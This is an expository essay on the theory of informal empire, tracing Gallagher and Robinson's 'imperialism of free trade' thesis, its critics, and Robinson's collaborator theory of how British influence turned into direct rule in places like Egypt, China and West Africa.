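# Collaborator theory and informal empire: when indirect influence turns into direct rule

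## What informal empire means

Informal empire is lasting foreign control over important decisions of a state that remains legally sovereign. The state has its own ruler and laws, and other governments treat it as independent, but in practice it cannot go against the wishes of an outside power on some matters, such as its tariff, its debts and the treatment of foreign merchants. In a formal empire, a foreign state holds sovereignty over a territory and governs it. Historians use the two terms together mostly for nineteenth-century Britain, which ruled India and also had great influence in countries it never ruled, such as Argentina and China. *Informal Empire* (Attard, 2022), a history of the term, quotes a president of Uruguay who in the 1890s compared himself to "the manager of a great ranch" with its directors in London.

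A foreign power can own a territory without controlling most of its decisions, or control them without owning it. Canadians settled most of their domestic affairs themselves in the later nineteenth century, although Canada was British territory. Egypt was never a British colony, but after 1882 a British army occupied it and British officials ran much of its government. Annexation is the legal act by which one state makes another's territory its own. A takeover, in the wider sense used here, occurs when a foreign power assumes a country's government, with or without annexing it.

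Political scientists call the controlling country the metropole and the places under its influence the periphery. Doyle (2025), summarizing the book *Empires* (1986), defines empires as relationships of effective political control that metropoles impose on peripheries, whether or not they hold legal title. In a passage reprinted in Postcolonial Brittany, Doyle writes that the metropole controls the weaker society's "effective sovereignty", meaning its internal and external policy, and insists that the periphery's weakness needs explaining as much as the metropole's strength and motives.

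It is harder to say how much influence amounts to control. *British Informal Empire* (Dean 1976), a study of China, sets a demanding standard. The metropolitan government must use pressure beyond ordinary market dealing, such as threats, loans or a blockade, the local government must yield to that pressure to its own disadvantage, and at least some people in the metropole must profit. Doyle's definition doesn't require profit, so control that loses money still counts as empire. But it does require control over policy in general, so a state that gives way only on tariffs might not qualify. A book on the Soviet collapse, excerpted in Perlego's *Informal empires*, bases its definition on "residual rights of control", the rights to decide whatever an agreement has left open. The dominant state gains nearly all of these rights in formal empire and a substantial part of them in informal empire.

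Under all of these definitions, informal control is hard to identify from the evidence. When it works well, the local government does what the outside power wants without military force. A government that wanted the same things for its own reasons would leave much the same record. Attard points out that Argentine leaders welcomed British trade and investment of their own accord.

### A scale of control

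*The Imperialism of Free Trade* (Gallagher and Robinson, 1953) made "informal empire" a standard term. It described British control as ranging from "a vague, informal paramountcy to outright political possession". Five steps cover most of that range.

| Form of control | What the outside power gains | What the local state keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial treaty | Fixed terms for its traders, such as low tariffs and open ports | Its ruler, army, revenue and foreign policy |
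| Foreign adviser | A voice in decisions that the ruler finds hard to ignore | The formal power to decide |
| Foreign control of finances | A hold on revenue and spending, usually for the benefit of creditors | The rest of government, so far as it can pay for it |
| Protectorate | Control of foreign relations, and often more | Its ruler and some internal government |
| Annexation | Sovereignty | No separate statehood, though local rulers may stay on as subordinates |

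Brazil is an early example of the first step. The British navy had carried the Portuguese royal family there to escape Napoleon, and in 1810 the British representative extracted a trade treaty that set a lower tariff on British goods than on goods from Portugal itself. The treaty was meant to be permanent. At Zanzibar, off East Africa, the British consul John Kirk gained so much influence that Britain could use the Arab claims to authority on the mainland. Egypt reached the third step in the 1870s. Heavy foreign borrowing had wrecked its finances, and Britain and France took joint control of them to protect the bondholders.

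At first, a protectorate was a cheap way for a European power to keep rivals out, because it only had to declare one and get its rivals to recognize it. Gallagher and Robinson note that after 1885 international law made the protecting state responsible for keeping order and administering the territory. This made protectorates much more expensive just as the European powers were dividing up Africa.

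Not every country went through these steps in order. Some stopped at a treaty, and others went from loose influence to annexation with little in between. Control could also loosen, as in India, which passed from informal to formal association with Britain and then, after the Second World War, back to an informal one. Gallagher and Robinson took the ease of such changes as evidence that the two kinds of empire differ in degree and not in nature.

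Legal labels can also mislead about how deeply foreigners interfere. Under indirect rule, a colonial power supervises a territory's own rulers or chiefs, who govern on its behalf, and under direct rule it replaces them with its own officials. Either can follow annexation. The scale in the University of Zurich's *Definition of Colonialism* therefore ignores legal status and measures the intensity of political domination. It runs from semi-colonialism, through indirect rule with little and then strong interference in internal affairs, to direct rule. This scale suits studies of how colonialism changed a society. Legal steps still matter for the question of when influence turns into takeover, because a government that annexes a territory accepts duties of defence and administration that it could previously leave to others.

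Extraterritoriality, the exemption of foreigners from local courts, appears often in the lower part of the scale. Britain and other powers secured it in China by treaty after the first Opium War of 1839–42. In the treaty ports, the coastal and river towns that China had opened to foreign trade, foreigners came under the jurisdiction of their own consuls and could live in districts that the foreign residents governed themselves. The British then widened this exemption into a foreign share in judging Chinese subjects, on soil that was still legally China's. Dean describes the Shanghai Mixed Court, created under British diplomatic pressure in 1864, where a Chinese magistrate nominally presided while foreign consular "assessors" sat beside him as co-judges. The court followed Western procedure and heard disputes among the Chinese of the treaty port as well as cases that Westerners brought against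 Chinese defendants. The historians Gregory Barton and Brett Bennett include the enforcement of extraterritorial privileges among the means of control in their 2010 definition of informal empire, which EPFL's *Informal empire* quotes.

### What historians believed before 1953

Before 1953 most historians of the British Empire studied the territories Britain owned. Their model was John Seeley, who wrote in *The Expansion of England* (1883) that the British had apparently conquered and settled half the world "in a fit of absence of mind". He meant this as a reproach, because conquest and settlement in the eighteenth century had not much affected how the English thought about themselves, and he found his own contemporaries still indifferent to it.

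According to Gallagher and Robinson, historians of this school judged imperial activity only by events in the formal empire. They saw the empire as an organism, held together by kinship and constitutional ties, that grew by its own laws. They divided the nineteenth century into imperialist and anti-imperialist periods by whether the formal empire was growing or shrinking, and by how strongly people in Britain believed in British rule overseas.

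Critics of empire explained expansion in terms of capital. J. A. Hobson, an English economist and radical, reported in *Imperialism* (1902) that expansionists thought expansion necessary, however costly, because other nations would cut into British trade wherever Britain held back. Hobson replied that it was a bad bargain for the nation but profitable for certain classes and trades within it. He traced expansion to surplus capital. Because incomes in Britain were so unequal, the rich saved more than they could profitably invest at home. They sent the surplus abroad and then wanted their government to protect it, by taking the territory if necessary. The historian A. J. P. Taylor inferred that the individual investor's character hardly mattered, since even a peaceable investor had to look for foreign investments and so was drawn into rivalry with the capitalists of other states. Hobson thought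 a fairer distribution of income at home would remove the pressure to expand. Lenin praised and used Hobson's book but did not think reform could do this. In a 1917 pamphlet, he defined imperialism as the final, monopoly stage of capitalism.

Seeley's followers and Hobson's disagreed about whether the empire was a good thing and what drove it, but they agreed on its chronology. Both believed that the mid-Victorians had been indifferent to empire, or even glad to be rid of it, and that a new age of imperialism began sometime after about 1870 or 1880. Lenin wrote that between 1840 and 1860 the leading British politicians had regarded the colonies' complete separation as inevitable and desirable. Both sides also linked the change to free trade. They argued that colonies looked like a needless expense while Britain believed in free trade, and that governments began to annex territory when that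 belief weakened.

Gallagher and Robinson described their predecessors this way in order to refute them, and the description is a little too simple. Lenin had classed Persia, China and Turkey as "semi-colonial", his category for countries that were neither colonies nor fully independent. Historians had not entirely missed the problem with the mid-Victorian years either. A volume of the *Cambridge History of the British Empire*, published in 1940, remarked that it was odd for the empire to have expanded while British policy, outside India, gave an impression of "obstinate reluctance" to extend it.

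### Where the phrase came from

The idea that trade could amount to empire is much older than the phrase "informal empire". In 1846 Edward Buller told the House of Commons that under free trade foreign nations would become valuable colonies to Britain "without imposing on us the responsibility of governing them". The German economist Friedrich List accused England of building a "universal empire" on the economic ruins of other nations. By the 1920s, following Britain's large capital exports before the First World War, economic historians in North America were writing of an "invisible empire" with London as its metropolis.

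Charles Ryle Fay, a Cambridge economic historian who had spent most of the 1920s in Toronto, coined the term "informal empire". Attard traces the coinage to a dilemma in British trade policy. In 1931 and 1932 Britain left the gold standard and put duties on imports, and at a conference in Ottawa in 1932 it agreed to favour producers inside the empire. British capital, buyers and expertise had done so much to develop Argentina's economy that in 1929 the British ambassador had privately called the country "an essential part of the British Empire", but as a foreign country it had no claim to preference. In an essay of January 1932 Fay wrote of "economic power, verging on empire". In lectures at Oxford the following year he described the choice facing British ministers as "Canada or the Argentine: formal empire or informal empire".

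Fay, who called himself a strong imperialist, used "informal empire" to mean the region in which British enterprise enjoyed something close to a monopoly. He denied that this need involve exploitation and thought that, strictly speaking, it was not empire at all. In a chapter for the 1940 *Cambridge History*, he credited the Royal Navy and Lord Palmerston, the foreign secretary who was readiest to use force abroad, with helping British enterprise. But once British traders had access to a country and their property was safe there, merchants and shipping companies did the rest. "Economic empire is sometimes the seed from which political empire grows," Fay said in the Oxford lectures, and political empire might in time give way to economic empire again.

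Keith Hancock, an Australian historian, reviewed the published lectures in 1934 and adopted the distinction, with reservations. In his *Survey of British Commonwealth Affairs* (1940), he described British expansion as a set of moving frontiers of settlement, trade, investment and plantation farming, none of them necessarily connected with a political frontier. A reviewer in *The Spectator* had made a similar point in 1938, observing that political empire often failed to follow economic empire, and often came as an afterthought when it did. Hancock insisted that economic empire was "only empire by metaphor". He preferred Adam Smith's term, a "Great Commercial Republic", because it suggested exchange between equals. For Hancock, as for Fay, informal empire was a sphere of trade, not a form of political control, even if the navy protected it. Gallagher and Robinson kept the term "informal empire"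 in 1953 and gave it the political meaning it has had since.

### Two questions about takeover

Hancock also asked what determines whether imperial rule follows trade. If it always did, he observed, most of the world would have been British in the nineteenth century, instead of about a quarter of it. He wondered whether some logic joined the traders' frontier to the frontier of imperial rule in some places and kept them apart in others, but he did not try to identify it.

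One answer is that governments take over when influence fails. This combines two claims that need separate tests. The first is that an outside power takes over where influence has failed, for example because the local government has stopped paying its debts, closed its ports or fallen to a rebellion. The outside power could also wait, accept the loss or look for someone else to deal with. The second claim is that where a foreign power did take over, influence had already broken down. The takeover may instead have had another cause, such as the approach of a rival power or the ambitions of settlers. Either claim could be true without the other. If most failures led to no takeover, the first claim would be false, but nearly every takeover could still have followed a failure. It is also possible that failure reliably led to takeover but most takeovers began in some other way.

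Robinson's later theory of collaboration, which explains both formal and informal empire through bargains with local people, bears on both claims. A list of colonies can test only the second claim, because it leaves out places where informal influence failed but direct rule did not follow. Testing the first requires countries like Argentina, which Britain never took over, even though a hostile government obstructed British trade in the 1840s and a later one defaulted on its debts.

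## Gallagher and Robinson's argument of 1953

John Gallagher and Ronald Robinson were young Cambridge historians back from the war when they published "The Imperialism of Free Trade" in August 1953. Robinson later called it a manifesto. According to Attard, Robinson recalled that they could accept neither the older Oxford historians' complacency about the empire nor the Marxists' denunciation of it. At the time, many on the British left thought American aid might turn Western Europe into a dependency of the United States, which made control without annexation easy to imagine. Vincent Harlow, an Oxford historian, had argued that Britain preferred trade to dominion after losing its American colonies. Gallagher and Robinson extended that idea to the whole nineteenth century.

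### The annexations that should not have happened

Gallagher and Robinson pointed out that Britain kept acquiring territory in the middle of the nineteenth century, when historians had said its governments did not care for empire. Between 1841 and 1851, Britain occupied or annexed New Zealand, the Gold Coast, Labuan (an island off Borneo), Natal, the Punjab, Sind and Hong Kong. For the next twenty years they listed Berar, Oudh, Lower Burma, Kowloon, Lagos, the neighbourhood of Sierra Leone, Basutoland, Griqualand and the Transvaal, with new colonies in Queensland and British Columbia. Britain gave up almost nothing over the same period. In 1865 a parliamentary committee recommended leaving all but one of the West African settlements, but the settlements were growing while it met.

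The list is a little padded. Britain carved Queensland out of New South Wales, which it already owned, and did not annex the Transvaal until 1877. Gallagher and Robinson also credited Gladstone's first government with annexing Basutoland in 1868, although Gladstone took office nine months later. Most of the list still stands, and it is enough to refute the idea that mid-Victorian governments had stopped expanding the empire, but it doesn't show why they expanded it. John Darwin points out in *Widening The Gap*, a paper written some fifty years after the article, that governors in India, for instance, often ignored London's vetoes on annexation and won its approval afterwards.

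In the supposedly imperialist decades after 1880, many ministers were reluctant to annex anything. When missionaries in Nyasaland (now Malawi) asked for help in 1888, the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, replied that Britain would be risking "tremendous sacrifices for a very doubtful gain".

### Expansion outside the colonies

Most British emigrants, foreign investment and exports went outside the formal empire. By 1880, according to the estimates Gallagher and Robinson used, Britons had accumulated £1,187 million in credit abroad, no more than one-sixth of it in the formal empire. By 1913 foreign investment had reached £3,975 million, and the empire's share was still somewhat less than half. More than 20 million people emigrated from the British Isles between 1812 and 1914, nearly 70 per cent of them to destinations outside the empire. The empire did not buy much more than a third of Britain's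 exports in any year of the nineteenth century. Gallagher and Robinson compared studying the colonies alone to judging an iceberg by the part above the water.

They also used the investment figures against Hobson and Lenin, arguing that if surplus capital had caused the annexations after 1880, it was odd that most of it still went outside the empire. But their own numbers fit this badly. If the empire's share rose from a sixth to more than about 40 per cent, more than half of the net increase between 1880 and 1913 was inside it. Their argument has to rest on which parts of the empire received the money. Darwin notes that after 1870 the great bulk of British investment beyond Europe went to countries of recent settlement, chiefly the United States, Canada, Australasia and Argentina. None of these was a new conquest. In tropical Africa, where most of the late annexations took place, Gallagher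 and Robinson thought the British were "merely scraping the bottom of the barrel".

### Imperialism as a political function

Gallagher and Robinson defined imperialism as "a sufficient political function" of the process of integrating new regions into an expanding economy, meaning that a government uses as much political force as economic expansion needs in a given place. Britain had little need to intervene where a foreign state already kept its ports open and protected merchants' property. It used force when the local state failed to provide satisfactory conditions for trade or strategy and was weak enough to coerce. Once a satisfactory government was in place, Britain intervened less and relaxed its control.

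Gallagher and Robinson explained self-government in Canada and the other settler colonies in the same way. Britain loosened constitutional control when it could rely on economic dependence and goodwill to hold a colony, and withheld self-government when it feared for its interests.

Gallagher and Robinson qualified their definition in two ways. Economic expansion did not always need imperialism, and Britain sometimes took a territory of little commercial value to protect something more valuable elsewhere. Its main interest in southern Africa, for example, was the sea route to the East. It annexed Natal in 1843 as part of a long effort to keep the Indian Ocean out of reach of the Boers, settlers of mainly Dutch descent who had founded republics inland.

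How tightly Britain controlled a territory tended to vary, they wrote, with six conditions:

- how much the territory was worth economically
- how strong its political institutions were
- how willing its rulers were to work with Britain for commercial or strategic ends
- whether the local society could absorb economic change without being controlled from outside
- whether politics in Britain and abroad left room for intervention
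- how much freedom of action Britain's European rivals left it

They did not say how much each of these conditions matters, or whether it makes direct rule more or less likely. Economic value did not always lead to British rule, since by 1913 Latin America held £999 million of British investment, over a quarter of the total abroad, and remained outside it. The effect of rivalry is even less clear. Britain can tighten its control if rivals leave it a free hand, but Gallagher and Robinson also explained the annexations in tropical Africa by the arrival of rivals, which took that free hand away.

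### "Trade with rule when necessary"

Gallagher and Robinson summed up mid-Victorian policy as "trade with informal control if possible; trade with rule when necessary", replacing earlier historians' formula of "trade not rule". They argued that the aims of British governments hardly changed during the century. In their view, mid-Victorian ministers annexed less often because informal methods were more often enough, and their successors annexed more because they faced stronger foreign competition.

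Their best evidence is that ministers tried alternatives before they annexed territory. Britain offered to recognize other powers' territorial claims in exchange for guarantees of free trade. It did so in a treaty with Portugal in 1884, in the arrangements over the Congo in 1885 and in an agreement with Germany over East Africa in 1886. Foreign governments would then pay to rule these places while British merchants kept their access. Between 1881 and 1889 Britain also chartered private companies to administer and finance new regions. Ministers who wanted territory for its own sake would hardly have tried so hard to avoid governing it.

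Gallagher and Robinson argued that British governments considered formal empire only where informal means had failed to protect British traders, missionaries or strategic interests, and that they did not refuse to rule in those cases. Their own examples limit the second claim to weak states. Britain hoped to make parts of the United States into economic dependencies, but American industrialists got tariffs passed against Britain. Russia refused free trade, so Britain encouraged grain-growing in the Ottoman Empire, whose government it could pressure. Informal means had failed in the United States and Russia, yet nobody in London proposed to annex either country.

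### How influence wears out a government

Gallagher and Robinson thought informal control might fail either because a rival approached or because foreign pressure could destroy the governments through which it worked. In regions settled by Europeans, they argued, strong governments grew up alongside British trade. Elsewhere, expansion disrupted local institutions so badly that "they tended to wear out and even collapse with use".

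China was one of their examples. The wars that Britain began there in 1840 and 1857 opened more of the country to trade, but foreign pressure also strained Chinese society, as shown by the Taiping Rebellion, a vast civil war. British ministers found this weakness embarrassing and tried to prop up the government in Peking. In Egypt, foreign loans and then foreign financial control provoked a revolt. Britain sent a force to restore the ruler's authority, but the intervention left him with too little for Britain to govern through him.

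If this is right, indirect influence can lead to direct rule even when the outside power wants only a friendly government, because its demands can exhaust that government's authority.

The contrast between European and non-European regions is the weakest part of the argument. Gallagher and Robinson themselves wrote that British trade had helped wreck Argentina's constitution in the 1820s. Japan opened its ports under foreign pressure in the 1850s, and the shogun's government fell in 1868, but a stronger state replaced it. Darwin observes that British intervention in Japan's civil war was out of the question. The 1953 article doesn't explain why some governments wore out while others recovered or gave way to more capable ones. Robinson later developed his theory of collaborators partly to explain this.

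### Free traders against empire

In *The Anti-Imperialism of Free Trade*, Oliver MacDonagh (1962) objected to Gallagher and Robinson's argument by setting the views of the leading free traders against the policy that the two had named after free trade. Prevost and Sharpe (2024), in *Liberal Politics and Empire*, describe replies of this kind, which stressed that Richard Cobden and John Bright, the best-known champions of free trade, had opposed imperial expansion. Cobden objected to the cost of governing colonies and to the danger of war. According to an article in the *Journal of Liberal History*, he thought that every new colony or sphere of influence could become a flashpoint with another great power. He was especially worried that British and American warships would clash over the Mosquito Coast, now part of Nicaragua. Since he included spheres of influence, his objection applied to informal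 empire as well as to colonies.

But Cobden and Bright did not run the Foreign Office. In 1857 Cobden won a vote in the House of Commons against Palmerston's government over its new war in China. Palmerston called an election and won, and Cobden and Bright were both defeated. MacDonagh's argument therefore mainly weakens the claim that belief in free trade drove Britain to expand, which is how Prevost and Sharpe summarize the 1953 article. It does much less to weaken the claim that governments preferred informal control and annexed when it failed, because Palmerston could have followed that rule despite Cobden's opposition.

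### Equal treatment or control?

In *The Imperialism of Free Trade: Some Reservations* (1968), D. C. M. Platt, a historian of British trade and diplomacy, argued that Gallagher and Robinson had credited mid-Victorian ministers with a view of their responsibilities that governments came to hold only later. These ministers wanted British merchants in places like Latin America to trade on the same terms as everyone else, but they did not seek special favours for them or think it their job to make British business succeed. In 1973 Platt added objections covering 1830 to 1860 and questioned how much the supposed informal empire had mattered to the British economy.

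One reply is that equal terms favour the strongest competitor. British manufactures were cheap and London dominated international finance, so a commercial treaty that favoured no country by name still brought Britain most of the benefit. This explains well who gained, but anyone who makes the reply concedes much of what Platt said about intentions. And if British industry produced the advantage without help from the government, it is harder to call the result political control.

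In China, British merchants had more than equal treatment. Britain shared its treaty privileges with other foreigners, but Chinese merchants had no consuls to try their cases. According to Dean, Britain sought preferential treatment there by means that included gunboats, political coercion and interference in internal affairs. Platt's objection is much stronger for Latin America after independence than for the treaty ports.

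The trade figures support Platt's doubts about economic importance. In 1840, according to Darwin, Europe and the Americas each took 40 per cent of British exports, Asia took 14 per cent and Africa 3 per cent. Merchants who wanted a more aggressive policy in China had so little influence that the Foreign Office could ignore them in the 1870s. Britain often used the most force where it sold comparatively little. Gallagher and Robinson could answer that force was needed where markets were closed, but then coercion and commercial success were often found in different places.

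### West Africa and the meaning of control

Gallagher and Robinson claimed that by the mid-Victorian years Britain had a suzerainty, a loose overlordship, over much of West Africa, exercised from Lagos and backed by a naval squadron. Martin Lynn examined this claim in a 1986 article on the years from about 1830 to 1870. He concluded, in a sentence Attard quotes, that the problem was "less empirical than conceptual". Historians could agree on what the British had done along the coast and still disagree about whether it was imperialism "in any real sense".

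In a later survey for the *Oxford History of the British Empire* (1999), Lynn judged that Britain had increased its trade in many regions but had failed to remake their societies in its own interest. Local rulers and traders were good at limiting how far British business could reach. Darwin describes how British merchants often did best by staying on the coast, while their local partners used trade profits to tighten their own monopoly over the interior.

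Gallagher and Robinson had already conceded part of this in their 1961 book *Africa and the Victorians*. In a passage reproduced by The Victorian Web, they called the results of free-trade imperialism among non-European peoples "disappointing, even disquieting". A defender can add that their argument never required informal control to succeed everywhere, and that it depends on some failures, because these lead to annexation.

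West Africa is a difficult case for that defence. Lynn (2009), in *The coming of colonial rule and the ending of legitimate trade*, traces the trouble of the 1880s to the palm oil trade. The trade had opened up from 1852, the British market for oil later contracted, and by the 1880s everyone in the trade had serious problems. If falling demand in Britain caused much of the crisis, the weakening of African governments cannot fully explain it. And British control could not have broken down if Britain had never really controlled these states.

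Attard (2022) thinks most of the dispute comes from the word "empire", which Gallagher and Robinson used in two senses. They applied it to actions by the British state, such as sending gunboats, imposing treaties and posting consuls, and also to the influence Britain had because politicians in self-governing countries wanted its capital, markets or protection. Attard regards only the first as imperialism in the usual sense, and attributes the second mainly to the local politicians' calculations. In lectures at Oxford in 1974, Gallagher himself spoke instead of a British "world system", of which the colonies were only the visible tip, and Darwin later adopted the phrase. Attard concludes that informal empire may never be empire in the literal sense but deserves a place among the word's extended meanings. This settles the vocabulary reasonably, but leaves open whether one kind of control replaced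 the other when the other failed.

### What would refute the rule?

Gallagher and Robinson were right that "refusals to annex are no proof of reluctance to control," but they could explain any annexation by saying that rule had become necessary, and any refusal by saying that informal control was enough. They treated grants of self-government as a change of method too. Unless there is some other way to tell when rule was necessary, nothing a British government did could count against their argument.

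To test the rule fairly, a historian has to judge how well informal control was working before looking at what Britain did next, for example by asking whether the local government was keeping its treaties, paying its debts and protecting foreign merchants. It would count against the rule if Britain had annexed countries where all this was going well and no rival was near, or if it had repeatedly stood aside while its influence collapsed in weak countries where it had large interests and was free to act. Ministers' private papers offer another check, since they might show that a government had wanted the territory from the start and passed over cheaper arrangements that would have worked.

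Such a test must also specify where the failure has to occur. Britain took Hong Kong as a base for its trade with China, not because an informal arrangement with the island's own rulers had broken down. Hong Kong and Natal both look like exceptions if the failure must occur in the territory itself, but almost any annexation can be made to fit if a failure anywhere in the region counts.

"Failure" also needs a careful definition. Gallagher and Robinson attributed the switch to formal rule in tropical Africa to the foreign challenge and the comparative lack of large, strong African states. Britain might therefore impose formal rule because a weak local government could not deliver what it wanted, or because a French or German expedition arrived while a capable government was still delivering it. If both cases count as failures of informal control, their argument no longer distinguishes local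 breakdown from foreign rivalry, which is the main competing explanation.

Darwin, in *Imperialism and the Victorians* (1997), read the same record differently. As Attard quotes him, informal empire was "the maximum influence that Victorian governments could exert". On this reading, Britain wanted more in many places but lacked the power to go beyond influence. Gallagher and Robinson would expect Britain to hold back in weak countries where influence was already working, even if it could have annexed them cheaply and safely. On Darwin's reading, it had less reason to hold back there.

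Darwin also doubts that British policy was steady enough to follow any rule. In *Widening The Gap* he lists its reversals, including advances and retreats in South Africa between 1842 and 1854 and again between 1877 and 1881. On the Gold Coast, Britain went from discussing withdrawal in 1865 to fighting a war by 1874. A government applying one rule could reverse itself this way if local conditions changed as quickly. The Gold Coast reversal would support Gallagher and Robinson if African rulers there had lost the ability to protect British trade in those nine years, but would count against them if the main change was in the opinions of ministers in London.

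## Robinson's theory of collaboration

In 1953 Gallagher and Robinson wrote that Britain ruled when it had to, but they didn't explain how to tell when that was. Robinson came closer to explaining this in "Non-European Foundations of European Imperialism: Sketch for a Theory of Collaboration", which he presented at an Oxford seminar in 1969 and published in 1972. Wm. Roger Louis, a historian of the British Empire, reprinted it in 1976 in a collection on the controversy that the 1953 article had started.

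Robinson complained that existing theories looked for the causes of imperialism almost entirely in Europe. He asked instead how "a handful of European pro-consuls" had managed to manipulate the societies of Africa and Asia, and how small nationalist elites later persuaded the pro-consuls to leave (quoted in Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues, *Cooperation and Empire*). His answer to both questions was collaborators. He used the word neutrally, without implying treason, for local people who carry out part of an outside power's purposes in return for something. Attard describes collaboration as the idea that made formal and informal empire "operational", since it explained how either could work from day to day.

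### Two bargains at once

European governments wanted a lot from countries overseas, including open markets, safe sea routes and the repayment of loans, but they did not want to spend much to get it. Robinson argued that empire had to be cheap, and that most of the money and men for it came from the invaded countries. Bührer and colleagues quote the historians Jane Burbank and Frederick Cooper, who say of empires in general that their rulers "could never send out enough governors, generals and tax collectors".

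Local elites could supply the authority that the foreigners lacked. A king, landlord or provincial governor already had people who paid him taxes and obeyed his orders. In return for using this authority for the foreigners, he might get money, weapons, trade, recognition of his title or protection from his enemies. British diplomats who came to Hyderabad in southern India from about 1779 had to follow the court's Indo-Persian manners. Hyderabad's ruler, the Nizam, would cooperate only if the British gave him troops to use against his Indian rivals.

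But the collaborator also had a bargain to keep at home. His followers obeyed him because he protected them, gave them offices and land, or upheld their religion and customs. Without their obedience he had nothing to offer foreigners, and Robinson considered this bargain the more important of the two.

The ruler's bargain with foreigners and his bargain with his own people limit each other. Suppose foreign merchants persuade him to cut his tariffs. He loses revenue that paid his soldiers, so he has to raise the land tax or let the soldiers go unpaid, and either can start a revolt. If he refuses the merchants, their government may stop lending him money or back his cousin's claim to the throne. He has to find concessions that satisfy the foreigners and that his own people will tolerate. The arrangement can last as long as such concessions exist. Rising foreign demands make them harder to find,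 as does anything that makes his followers less patient, such as a bad harvest or a humiliating treaty. Foreign help makes them easier to find if the ruler can share it out, for example as jobs or trade profits.

Robinson blamed many failures on the outside powers, which gave their collaborators too little in return. He argued that even a very unequal bargain had to recognize some interests on both sides to last.

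The arrangement breaks down when the collaborators refuse to deliver what the outside power wants, or are no longer able to. An outside power can threaten or bribe a ruler who refuses to cooperate, or help a rival replace him. But threats are useless against a willing ruler who has lost control of his country, and foreign troops sent to rescue him may convince his remaining followers that he is a puppet.

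All this assumes that each side understood the other's politics well enough to make a deal. Bührer and colleagues cite the historian Jürgen Osterhammel's reply to scholars influenced by Edward Said's *Orientalism* (1978), who have often treated European ideas about other societies as fantasies. Osterhammel argues that Europeans sent out so few people and so little equipment that they could hardly have expanded in ignorance of the societies they entered. They could still make serious mistakes. A consul who overestimated a ruler's authority might ruin him by demanding something he was afraid to refuse but could not safely grant.

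### How influence becomes rule

Robinson used the same mechanism to explain four things that historians had usually explained separately. Informal control lasted while collaborators could keep both bargains. When they could no longer do so, the outside power had to either give up its interests in the country or intervene directly to protect them. If it took the country over, the available collaborators largely determined how it governed. Colonial rule ended when the rulers ran out of people willing to work with them.

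Robinson's argument does not imply that every breakdown of collaboration leads to direct rule. To predict what an outside power would do, a historian also needs to know how much it had at stake, how much intervention would cost and whether a rival was likely to move in. The theory covers none of these in detail and is better suited to explaining why a government had to decide whether to intervene.

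Takeover changed the terms of collaboration without ending it. The foreigners now controlled taxation, appointments and the courts, so they had much more to offer and could play one group off against another. They could dismiss a chief who displeased them, but they still needed someone to do his work. Bührer and colleagues add that older local institutions shaped colonial government most where they were useful for collecting revenue or obtaining labour. Colonial officials later simplified many of these institutions, sometimes to centralize them and sometimes because they had never understood them.

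### Settlers and samurai

Robinson thought European settlers made the best collaborators. Those in Canada and Australia had brought British laws, institutions and trading habits, so nobody had to remake local society before British business could operate there. The settlers sold wheat and wool to Britain and borrowed in London to build railways. A colonial politician who kept the British market open and the loans coming in pleased both British investors and his own voters. Since his bargains with these two groups hardly conflicted, Britain could let the colony run its internal affairs and still keep most of its influence.

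In much of Asia and Africa, foreign trade affected a smaller part of the economy, and the people who gained from it often lacked political authority. A merchant in a Chinese port could grow rich from trading with the British but have no power over a village fifty miles inland. Europeans therefore needed political bargains with rulers and officials, many of whom gained little from foreign trade and had good reason to fear its effects.

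This comparison explains a lot, but it makes settler colonies sound more harmonious than they were. The domestic bargain was easy to keep partly because settlers excluded from it most of the people they had dispossessed. Settler colonies could also be expensive for Britain. In the 1860s it sent thousands of soldiers to New Zealand to fight Māori in wars that began largely over land the settlers wanted. Even if the colony's voters and British investors agreed about wool prices, the British treasury still paid for the conquest.

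Outside the British colonies, foreign residents could have interests quite different from their home government's. In *Empire building in the Pacific* (1997), Rigby draws on Robinson's ideas and credits European and American residents with building empires in Hawaii and Samoa. In the 1870s speculators claimed more land in Samoa than the islands contained. They often supplied rifles to one group of Samoans, who used them to drive another group off the land. The displaced owners usually came back, so the speculators wanted a compliant government that would protect their claims. Their demands created much of the disorder that then seemed to require outside intervention.

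Robinson used Japan as his example of successful non-European collaboration. The samurai who overthrew the shogun in 1868, mostly from south-western domains, bought foreign machinery, hired foreign experts and kept the country open to trade. They also abolished the domains, taxed land in money and conscripted an army, while presenting the new state as the restoration of an ancient monarchy. By 1899 foreigners in Japan had lost their exemption from its courts. In Robinson's terms, Japan's leaders gave Westerners enough of what they wanted and used the relationship to build power at home. He contrasted them with the mandarins who governed China and the pashas of Egypt, who tried to satisfy both sides and failed.

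It is less clear that the theory explains Japan's success. Many of the men who took power had wanted to expel the foreigners only a few years earlier, and they modernized the country largely to resist foreign control. They count as collaborators under Robinson's definition because they served some Western purposes, but so broad a definition would also cover almost any government that trades with a stronger power. Japan's leaders also began with advantages, including a long tradition of administration and a monarchy they could unite the country around. Robinson describes well what they had to achieve, but he explains less about why they managed it when others did not.

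### The "excentric" idea of 1986

In "The Excentric Idea of Imperialism, with or without Empire" (1986), Robinson widened the argument. He used "excentric" to mean off-centre, and looked for the source of imperialism in the relations between Europe and other societies. Bührer and colleagues quote his remark that its "true metropolis" lay neither at the centre nor on the periphery, "but in their changing relativities". The historian Helmut Reifeld reports that Robinson now questioned explanations centred on Europe as well as those centred outside it, and denied that any interpretation should come first. He recommended studying how Europeans and non-Europeans worked together, and how each side judged the unequal deals between them.

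Robinson also described these relations as markets in which competition or monopoly affected what each party could get. This helps with a problem in the 1953 article, which gave foreign rivalry contradictory effects. A ruler can ask for more when Britain and France are both courting him, because he can turn to one if the other presses him too hard. If they agree to divide the region between them, he loses this leverage at once, even though nothing in his own country has changed. Competition can also hurt him, for example if each power arms a different claimant to his throne. But if rivalry affects the terms of collaboration this much, local breakdown and foreign competition are harder to treat as separate causes of takeover.

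The later essay is more balanced than the 1972 one but harder to test. If causes in Europe, in the local society and in relations among the powers all matter, and none has priority, almost any takeover will fit. Attard quotes the historian Ronald Hyam's description of Robinson as "almost hypnotised" by the search for a unifying concept, and notes that Robinson was also absorbing the language of dependency theory, which holds that rich countries shape the economies of poor ones to serve their own needs. The 1972 essay makes stronger claims, so it is better suited to checking against particular cases.

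### Is it a truism?

Ranajit Guha, the Indian historian who led the Subaltern Studies group, thought it unsurprising that the British in India had relied on Indians. He wrote in *Dominación sin hegemonía*, the Spanish edition of his book on colonial India, that any government that does not rest on force alone must rely to some extent on the collaboration of the people it rules. Bührer and colleagues partly agree that Robinson's thesis was a truism, but reply that most earlier historians had ignored collaborators. They also observe that the theory, unlike the 1953 article, never provoked an intense debate. This may be because few people wanted to deny its premise.

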